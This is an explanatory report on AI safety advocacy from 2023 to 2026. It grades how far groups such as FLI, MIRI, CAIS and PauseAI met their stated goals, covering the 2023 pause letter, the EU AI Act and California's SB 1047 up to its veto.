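# AI safety advocacy since 2023: stated goals compared with actual outcomes

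## Who turned to advocacy, and how their goals can be scored

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. For most of its history it consisted of researchers and the donors who funded them. From 2023 some of its organisations put much more effort into persuading governments and the public, and activists founded new groups that did little else. They wanted pauses in AI development, an international treaty, greater public concern, and laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws often define these models by the computing power used to train them. By December 2026, more than three and a half years after the first of these campaigns, enough time had passed to compare many of the goals with the results.

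### Before and after ChatGPT

Before 2023, most AI safety organisations did technical research or helped others do it. The central problem was alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, had worked on alignment since about 2003 and aimed its outreach at technical people who might join the work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started in 2014 and began giving research grants the next year, according to the timeline in its *Our history*.

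People in the field who wanted to influence governments mostly tried to do it from inside. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a talent pipeline into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Few organisations addressed the public. FLI was an exception, though its best-known film, *Slaughterbots* (2017), was about autonomous weapons. FLI says the film has had more than 100 million views.

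OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Progress now looked faster, which left less time for research to pay off, and officials had started to listen. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum in December 2023 by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday scenario was. Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of 2023. He and his colleagues had concluded that alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time and that governments might now act. The Center for AI Policy, a new lobbying group, announced that it wanted to pass a law in "this policy window".

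Three existing organisations changed course or expanded their campaigning:

- MIRI changed its strategy during 2023 and announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.
- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit that dates from 2022, added a lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which Cause IQ, a database of non-profits, dates to July 2023.
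- FLI published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause, and in February 2026 launched a US campaign that could cost up to $8 million, as announced by Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*.

Three groups were new:

- PauseAI began in Utrecht in May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma founded it; its first protest took place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).
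- ControlAI was at work by 2023, when FLI listed it as a partner; it drafts bills and lobbies politicians in Britain and the United States.
- The Center for AI Policy began in 2023 to lobby the US Congress, and stopped most of its work around May 2025, citing a lack of funding, according to Longterm Wiki.

Of the three older organisations, MIRI best fits the word "pivot". By April 2024 its "new top priority" was public communication and policy change, as Stewart wrote in the institute's newsletter. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) kept doing research and added advocacy. *AISN #28* (2023) and *AISN #45* (2024), its two annual reviews, both list research, field-building and advocacy as its three pillars. In 2023 the Action Fund had two employees and spent about $139,000, while CAIS gave around 200 researchers free use of a computing cluster. FLI had campaigned for years, but its campaigns became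 larger and more focused on advanced AI.

These differences affect how much research was given up for advocacy. A new group staffed by volunteers takes little away from research, but MIRI's staff had already been doing research. One contributor to MIRI's announcement dissented in a footnote, arguing that research remained the institute's greater strength and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

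American tax law also affected how much each group could lobby. A charity with 501(c)(3) status may do only limited lobbying. Bourgon named this as a constraint on MIRI, which therefore works with organisations that can lobby more. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and ControlAI's American arm have 501(c)(4) status, which allows far more lobbying. If MIRI had any influence, some of it may therefore appear in other groups' records.

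### Pause, halt and pacing

Campaigners, companies and journalists have used several words for slowing AI interchangeably. A pause is a temporary stop to training models above a stated level. FLI's March 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. A halt has no end date and lasts until stated conditions are met. MIRI wants governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands such systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states the objective more bluntly, as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

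PauseAI, despite its name, also wants a halt. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked governments to stop the training of any system that surpasses GPT-4 until people have learned to make such systems safe and can "keep them under democratic control". Under the proposal, if alignment turns out to be unsolvable, such training should never go ahead. The rule would cover any model that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), uses more than 10^25 computing operations in training, or is expected by its developers to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Every member state of the United Nations would sign a treaty to put the rule into effect.

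Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed it in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The plan starts with giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally to coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that the idea of a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. A company could complete the first step without interrupting a training run, so successful pacing would not by itself meet the goals of PauseAI or MIRI, although it might bring those goals closer.

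It also helps to distinguish halting AI development from giving a government the power to halt it, since a government could have that power and never use it. The Center for AI Policy, for example, wanted Congress to create a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware, license advanced systems and hold emergency powers to shut down frontier development. It called this a "stop button".

ControlAI made the same distinction in June 2026, after Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. News outlets around the world reported this as a call for a pause. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* corrected them and advised readers not to "take deliberately vague statements as wins", which is also good advice for anyone scoring these campaigns. The correction is more credible because ControlAI had an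 obvious interest in claiming progress.

### Grading the goal, then the credit

People tend to describe their aims afterwards in terms of what they got, so the goal has to come from a public document dated before the result. In the *2023 Annual Report* (2025) of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), its leaders cited the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which the British government hosted in November 2023, as a sign that the world had grasped the urgency. They wrote that after the summit, but FLI had also published recommendations in September 2023, one of which asked governments to meet again every six months. FLI's leaders counted this recommendation as followed because South Korea and France had agreed to host further summits. A fair grade is "partly met", since the Seoul summit took place roughly on schedule in May 2024, but the French one took place nine months later, in February 2025.

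Many goals lack deadlines. The Center for AI Policy's "policy window" is a loose deadline, while MIRI, in its communications strategy, asks only for a shutdown "before it is too late". An open-ended goal could stay pending forever, so it is scored as not met, with the date of assessment, until it is achieved.

Organisations often have a fallback goal as well as a headline one, and each needs its own grade. MIRI's headline goal is an international halt. Its fallback, if the political will for a halt is lacking, is an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. If governments built the off switch but carried on training, MIRI would have met its fallback goal and missed its headline one, which a single grade would not show.

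| Grade for the goal | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Met | Everything in the stated goal happened, by the deadline if there was one |
| Partly met | A substantial part happened, or all of it happened late |
| Not met | The result is missing, and no pending decision is due to settle the matter |
| Reversed | Policy or practice moved the opposite way, for example when a government forbids the rule the campaign wanted |
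| Too early to say | A deadline, vote or trial period that will settle the matter still lies ahead |

None of these grades shows whether the campaign made any difference, so credit needs a separate grade. Suppose a group demands in January that parliament pass a law by the end of the year requiring AI companies to report serious accidents. In June an AI system locks a hospital out of its records. In September parliament passes a reporting law that the health ministry had drafted before the group existed. The goal would be graded "met" even though the group did nothing to bring it about.

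Now suppose the hospital has no accident and the ministry has no draft. The group spends the spring briefing legislators, and eleven of them put the requirement into a bill, citing the briefings as their reason. The upper house rejects the bill by two votes. The goal is scored "not met", even though the group changed what eleven legislators did and the next parliament has a bill to start from.

The two stories differ in their counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the campaign. The law in the first story would still have passed, but in the second there would have been no bill. The hospital accident is a confounder, another event or force that could explain the same outcome. Laws and treaties rarely have a single cause, so a campaign can usually hope to show at most a contribution, meaning that it was one of several causes.

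Many things besides a campaign can affect its outcome, including new models, accidents and fear for jobs. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026. If a law passes because people are worried about jobs, warnings about extinction may have contributed little to it.

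Credit has three grades. "Documented contribution" requires evidence from outside the campaign that ties it to the result, such as a legislator who names a briefing as the reason for a vote, or a law that repeats a campaign's draft. "Plausible contribution" applies when the campaign reached the right people before they decided, but other causes could have produced the same decision. "No evidence of contribution" applies when the public record contains no such link. A campaign with this last grade may still have contributed, because officials seldom say publicly who persuaded them and private meetings may leave little trace.

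### From output to final outcome

A campaign usually goes through several steps to reach its goal. An output is something the campaign itself produces, such as a briefing, a petition signature, a book or a protest. An intermediate outcome is a change in other people that falls short of the goal, such as a lawmaker's public support or a shift in the polls. A final outcome is the change the campaign exists to achieve, such as a law in force, a treaty or a stop to training.

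PauseAI's *Theory of Change* follows this ladder closely. The outputs are volunteers' protests, letters to politicians, articles and videos. The intermediate outcomes are greater public awareness and support, and then "a feeling of responsibility" among politicians, who PauseAI expects will start negotiating a treaty. (PauseAI also describes a second route, through the few companies that make advanced AI chips possible, any of which could stall the industry by stopping work.) Any step can fail to lead to the next. A protest may get good press coverage but change few minds, and a worried public may still vote on other issues.

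Some goals are low on the scale from the start. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, lists convening lawmakers and educating policymakers as parts of its approach. An organisation can meet goals like these by doing its routine work, so meeting them is little evidence of an effect on policy.

Most organisations' accounts of their own success also stop at these rungs. The "key milestones" in PauseAI's *About Us* are nearly all protests, from one at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to one at Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. FLI's report for 2023 lists more than 33,000 signatures on its letter and mentions in more than 1,300 articles within six months. MIRI's newsletter reports that an article by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was the most viewed page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing.

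In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In its review of the year, CAIS claimed that the statement "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in Britain and the United States. The evidence is that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, replied that the government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and that the White House press secretary answered a question about it. The president of the European Commission also quoted the statement in full in an annual address. This shows that the statement reached people in power, but it is weak evidence that any of them changed their minds, and it doesn't show what they did next.

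This pattern has ordinary reasons. A group can count its own protests and press mentions within weeks, and nobody will dispute its claim to them. A treaty may take a decade, and many groups will have contributed to it. A group still has to report something in its annual review, and after one year an honest count of early results like protests and press mentions may be all it can offer.

Some advocacy groups also reported their results while raising money. CAIS closed its 2023 review with a request for donations, and PauseAI described its track record in a post arguing that funding its work was among the best uses of a donor's money. Their claims may still be true, but groups are unlikely to list their failures when asking for donations.

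Outside assessments would help, but some of the existing ones are by people with ties to the group they assess. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), lgonza and a co-author judged the group's work with British parliamentarians to be among the fastest and most resource-efficient advocacy campaigns they had found in recent British political history. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some of ControlAI's staff. They disclosed this conflict of interest, let ControlAI comment on the draft, and published the assessment in parts so that readers could criticise it. Readers can therefore check the comparison, and have good reason to do so before relying on it.

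## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated its open letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI's staff wrote it in consultation with outside experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. When the press picked it up on 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter's goals are easier to compare with its outcomes than those of most later campaigns, because FLI specified both a threshold and a duration for the pause.

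### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Research on weaker systems and the sale of existing products could continue.

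The threshold was imprecise, because "more powerful" has no unit and OpenAI had not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) suggested a limit on the computing power used in a training run but gave no figure. FLI also did not say who would check that the companies had stopped. Its policy paper *Policymaking in the Pause* (12 April 2023) came closer to an answer, proposing that governments monitor the use of computing power in data centres and that software built into AI chips alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Building such a system would almost certainly have taken longer than six months.

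FLI wanted the companies to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols with independent experts, who would also audit them. Systems that followed the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also asked for seven longer-term measures, most of which it spelled out in the policy paper:

- regulators dedicated to AI, with the power to demand impact assessments and act on them;
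- tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, with access to that power conditional on a risk assessment;
- watermarking and similar methods, to tell synthetic content from real and to trace leaked models;
- audits and certification by accredited outsiders before a company deploys a powerful general-purpose model;
- strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were not careless;
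- public money for technical safety research, including at least a quarter of the resources of any new national AI laboratory;
- institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI will cause.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledged in its FAQs that the other measures in its open letter would take longer than six months. Only the pause had a deadline, around the end of September 2023.

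### What the laboratories did

No leading laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had hardly responded by 30 March, according to *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023). On 13 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the company was not training a successor to GPT-4, and complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. On 16 May he told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months, and in June he said it was "nowhere close" to doing so, according to *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (The Decoder, 2023).

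If Altman's statements were accurate, OpenAI did roughly what FLI wanted for most of the six months. But OpenAI had not agreed to a pause, nobody verified one, and its competitors carried on. Altman also had another reason to wait, since he had said in April that the era of giant models was over (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*).

Other companies released new models during the period, including Google's PaLM 2 in May 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 in July. None of these was clearly more powerful than GPT-4, so their release did not breach the letter's terms. However, Google was already developing Gemini in May as its most powerful system yet, and when it released the first version in December, it reported that the largest model beat GPT-4 on most tests. Investment also continued, and the chatbot company Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion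 in June. Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

The pause is graded "not met", and so is the moratorium, because no government imposed one. Amodei later argued, as The Indian Express also reported, that the models of 2023 were too weak. His argument is about whether the goal was a good one, so it doesn't change the grade.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Inflection, gave the White House voluntary commitments to have outside experts test new models before release, protect their models from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The commitments covered models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. FLI's letter had used nearly the same threshold, but it called for a pause in training such models, while the companies promised to test them. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director,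 dismissed the commitments as "not nearly up to the task" in an interview for Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*. In September 2026 Altman was still promising to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

### What the organisers said afterwards

FLI marked the end of the six months with a press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). In it, FLI claimed that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and listed what had happened since: a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public concern. FLI also included a statement from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter. He wrote that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but that "no new laws have passed".

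Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Albergotti (2023) in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that he had never expected an immediate pause, and that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He said this in September, so it cannot replace the goal published in March. However, nine days after the date on the letter, FLI wrote in its FAQs that the proposed pause could "help channel the political will" for regulation. That is early enough to count as a second goal, and politicians were certainly paying more attention by September. It is harder to say how much of that attention FLI caused, because ChatGPT had been spreading quickly since November 2022.

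By then Aguirre had turned to the coming British summit at Bletchley Park, which he told Axios was the best chance of slowing AI down. He also pointed out that China required approval for products such as chatbots, and he took this as proof that governments could slow releases if they wanted to.

A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) conceded in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up". He credited governments with real progress, citing President Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. He also complained that companies still faced little or no legal liability when people used their systems to do harm.

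### The EU AI Act before and after the letter

The dated drafts of the AI Act make it a good test of FLI's claim to have opened the way to regulation. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal ran to 108 pages, used the word "chatbot" once and did not deal with general-purpose systems. Member states were debating what to do about such systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date*. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022 (*Council of EU*, 2022). Under that version, general-purpose systems that companies might use for high-risk purposes would face the same rules as high-risk systems.

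The European Parliament came to agree later. In February 2023 Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading its work on the bill, said that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth, according to Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023). Within weeks ChatGPT was sending lawmakers "back to the drawing board", according to Politico's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*. On 14 March, eight days before the date on FLI's letter, Tudorache and his colleague Brando Benifei presented a draft that would have required OpenAI to submit GPT-4 to external audits of its performance, predictability and safety, according to Meyer's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI* (2023).

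On 17 April the twelve members working on the Act published an open letter. According to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023), they disagreed with FLI's "more alarmist statements" but accepted what they called its core message, that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". The Members of the European Parliament (2023) also promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", the large models behind products like ChatGPT, and called for a global summit. The same day, Tudorache and Benifei proposed that companies disclose the copyrighted material they train on. The group agreed on its draft in 11 days, and Reuters described copyright, which FLI's letter had not mentioned, as a core part of it.

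| Provision | First appeared | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots must tell users that they are AI | Before the letter (2021 proposal) | In force since August 2026 |
| Rules for general-purpose systems with high-risk uses | Before (Council, December 2022) | High-risk rules delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| External audits of general-purpose models | Before (draft of 14 March 2023) | Weakened: providers may test their own models |
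| Disclosure of training material | After (17 April 2023) | In force since August 2025, as a published summary |
| Extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | After (negotiations in late 2023) | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

The evidence in the table for FLI's claim is mixed. External audits were among FLI's main requests, but they were in the draft before the letter and were weaker in the final law. The extra duties for the most advanced models are closer to what FLI wanted, and they were added after the letter. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. FLI had suggested a threshold of this type in its FAQs, but researchers and officials had also been discussing such thresholds elsewhere.

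The general-purpose rules nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding requirements for foundation models. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* reports that one member of the European Parliament called this "a declaration of war". Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December, according to a Council press release reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023).

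FLI had supported the EU's AI Act before it wrote the letter, so its work in Brussels may have mattered more than the call for a pause. In April 2023, researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and other groups also asked the EU to regulate general-purpose AI, in a brief with 57 further signatories, according to Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*.

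The letter's rating for the general-purpose rules is "plausible contribution." The lawmakers' reply is good independent evidence that FLI reached the people writing the law, and the letter probably added urgency. But the lawmakers had begun drafting the rules before it came out, and ChatGPT would have given them a reason to finish without the letter.

The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to obtain access to models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data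 Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In July 2026 the EU published amendments, the AI Omnibus, that delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendments did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. It is too early to know how strictly the AI Office will use its powers. An official told Tech Policy Press that the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

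### The score, request by request

Most of the progress on FLI's other requests has been in Europe. The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of January 2024 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest Wave of Obligations Under the EU AI Act Take Effect*, 2025). In the United States, Biden's executive order required developers to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

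| Request | Grade | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause above GPT-4 | Not met | No leading laboratory announced one |
| Government moratorium | Not met | No government imposed one |
| Shared safety protocols | Partly met | The EU has had a code of practice since July 2025, but it is voluntary and sets a lower bar than "beyond a reasonable doubt" |
| Regulators dedicated to AI | Partly met | The EU has one; Congress has not created one |
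| Tracking of models and computing power | Partly met | The EU oversees the most advanced models, but access to computing power does not depend on a risk assessment |
| Watermarking and provenance | Partly met | EU rules require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but not watermarks in the models themselves |
| Outside audits and certification | Not met | EU law does not require outside certification of general-purpose models before release |
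| Liability for harm | Too early to say | The Commission dropped a directive on AI liability in 2025; a wider directive that extends strict product liability to software is due to apply from 9 December 2026 |
| Public money for safety research | Partly met | Britain has funded a public institute since 2023, but FLI's 25 per cent share has not become a standard |
| Institutions for economic and political disruption | Not met | FLI did not describe them, and neither the EU nor the United States has built one for this purpose |

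FLI also says in *Developing possible AI rules for the US* that several proposals in Congress reflect its recommendations. These proposals are intermediate outcomes at best until one becomes law.

### From a pause to a prohibition

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It asked for recognition of the risk but, unlike FLI's letter, for no specific action. CAIS set out its policy views in separate documents such as *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, which backed measures that other groups had already proposed. The statement launched with more than 350 signatures, about a hundredth of FLI's eventual total, but CAIS had sought out experts and public figures. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed FLI's letter.

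The statement's request for recognition was partly met. Several leaders acknowledged the risk within months, and European law now requires the makers of the most advanced models to address loss of control. But no major government gives extinction from AI the same priority as nuclear war.

The difference between the two lists of signatories is relevant to an objection from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and Inflection AI. He told Axios in September 2023 that FLI had hurt its own cause because the letter's authors were "virtue signaling", as if only they cared about humanity, and had lost credibility with the developers whose help they would need. City AM's *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as 'anti-humanist'* reported that he made a similar complaint at a London festival that month. He also argued there that larger models could be safer, according to *LinkedIn co-founder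 Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as 'foolish'* (Prakash, 2023).

Hoffman had money at stake, since Inflection was building large models. Still, Altman's remark about missing nuance suggests that at least one important developer found the letter unconvincing. The extinction statement is weaker evidence for Hoffman's view than it seems, because it didn't commit the companies to anything and they had reason to prefer it whatever they thought of FLI. Company leaders also signed it alongside safety campaigners two months after the letter, despite the dispute.

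FLI's leaders answered this kind of criticism only indirectly. FLI argued in its FAQs that the companies would like a pause but felt unable to stop while others raced ahead. Tegmark told Semafor he was pleased that people far outside AI had started saying "the future shouldn't be decided by tech bros". By March 2024, Aguirre had concluded that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside". If he is right, FLI needed credibility with legislators and voters more than with developers.

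FLI's next big statement fits that view. It was released in October 2025 (FLI's website dates it 22 September) and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". FLI's website shows 134,015 signatures, compared with 31,810 for the 2023 letter.

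FLI had gone from calling for a pause of at least six months to calling for a halt with no end date, but it had also changed what would be halted. The 2023 letter applied to the next training run at a handful of companies, while the 2025 statement applies to a technology that does not yet exist. The statement contains no measure, such as computing power or a test score, of when a company has started to develop that technology, so a company could keep training larger models and deny that the prohibition covered any of them. By December 2026 no government had adopted the prohibition, so it scores "not met".

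## California's SB 1047: the veto and the laws that followed

While the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was asking AI companies to pause voluntarily, other campaigners tried to bind them by law in California, where most of them are based. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It included a numerical threshold and a list of duties, which FLI's statements did not. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. On 29 September 2025, he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

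### What the sponsors promised

In California the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and the outside groups that formally stand behind it are its sponsors. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice (now Encode AI), and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic issues. They and Wiener set out their aims in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

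- Developers of the most powerful models would have a legal duty to take "basic precautions", such as safety tests before release and protection against hackers.
- The state's attorney general could hold a developer accountable if its carelessness caused severe harm or an imminent threat to the public.
- California would build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups.

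On the sponsors' campaign website, SafeSecureAI, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* also listed protection for whistleblowers and a requirement that cloud companies know who was renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. The sponsors did not all have the same priorities. Economic Security California Action devoted its announcement, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), to CalCompute.

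The bill would not have paused AI development. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it neither created a licensing system nor banned models above a given size. Its sponsors acknowledged on their website that many leading developers already did similar testing and disclosure.

### How the bill would have worked

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. This computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk, and according to Wiener's office no existing model had reached it. The bill also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency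 could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would change only with inflation.

The duties all concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model's criminal conduct with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity counted too.

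The bill would have required developers to secure a model against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Developers would also have had to publish a copy, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and put senior staff in charge of carrying it out.

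The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and state in the protocol when it would do so. Critics called this a kill switch. The requirement covered training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

The bill required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it, add safeguards, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would judge that risk themselves and would not need a permit.

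From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to undergo an independent audit every year and publish a redacted version of the report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access.

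The attorney general could sue a developer for damages and for a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training computation, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat violation.

Wiener had weakened several of these provisions while the bill was in the legislature. The first version let developers make a "positive safety determination", which Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains as a reasonable belief that a model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. The most important changes came on 15 August 2024. Nathan Calvin, then the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener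 dropped a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency under a nine-member board. He also replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard, and removed the threat of perjury charges.

He also limited the penalties on developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. A company could therefore ignore its own safety protocol without a fine as long as nothing went wrong, although a court could still order it to fix a dangerous flaw, as the Future of Life Institute explained in a note for journalists. Some of the August changes made the bill stronger. Developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports instead of sending them only to the state, and auditors would have to follow binding rules instead of guidance.

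### The votes, the campaign and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors listed supporters including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, large unions such as SEIU and SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, and Elon Musk. More than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September to ask Newsom to sign. Anthropic judged the bill good on balance, though its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "not certain of this" and still found parts of the text worrying or ambiguous.

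OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, as did the California Chamber of Commerce, which argued that it would stifle innovation. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom opposing it and called the dangers "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

According to Wikipedia, a poll commissioned by one of the bill's sponsors found that 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks, and 86% considered it an important priority for the state to develop AI safety rules. The sponsors counted "77% of California voters" among the bill's supporters, but the poll shows that their general aim was popular and is weak evidence of support for SB 1047 itself. As described, the question about testing did not mention the audits, fines or shutdowns that opponents were fighting over, and few people object to safety tests when they aren't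 told the cost.

Newsom gave three main reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, because small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that it ignored whether a company was using its model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and so applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He also wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of how AI was developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and promised to work with the legislature and outside experts on another approach.

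Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office could have raised these points while the bill could still be amended. Newsom's first reason is also hard to reconcile with his later approval of SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its heaviest duties only to companies with large revenues, so it too leaves out small specialised models. The two bills differ mainly in what they require of companies, which suggests that those requirements, and the industry's objections to them, mattered more to Newsom than the threshold.

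### From the veto to SB 53

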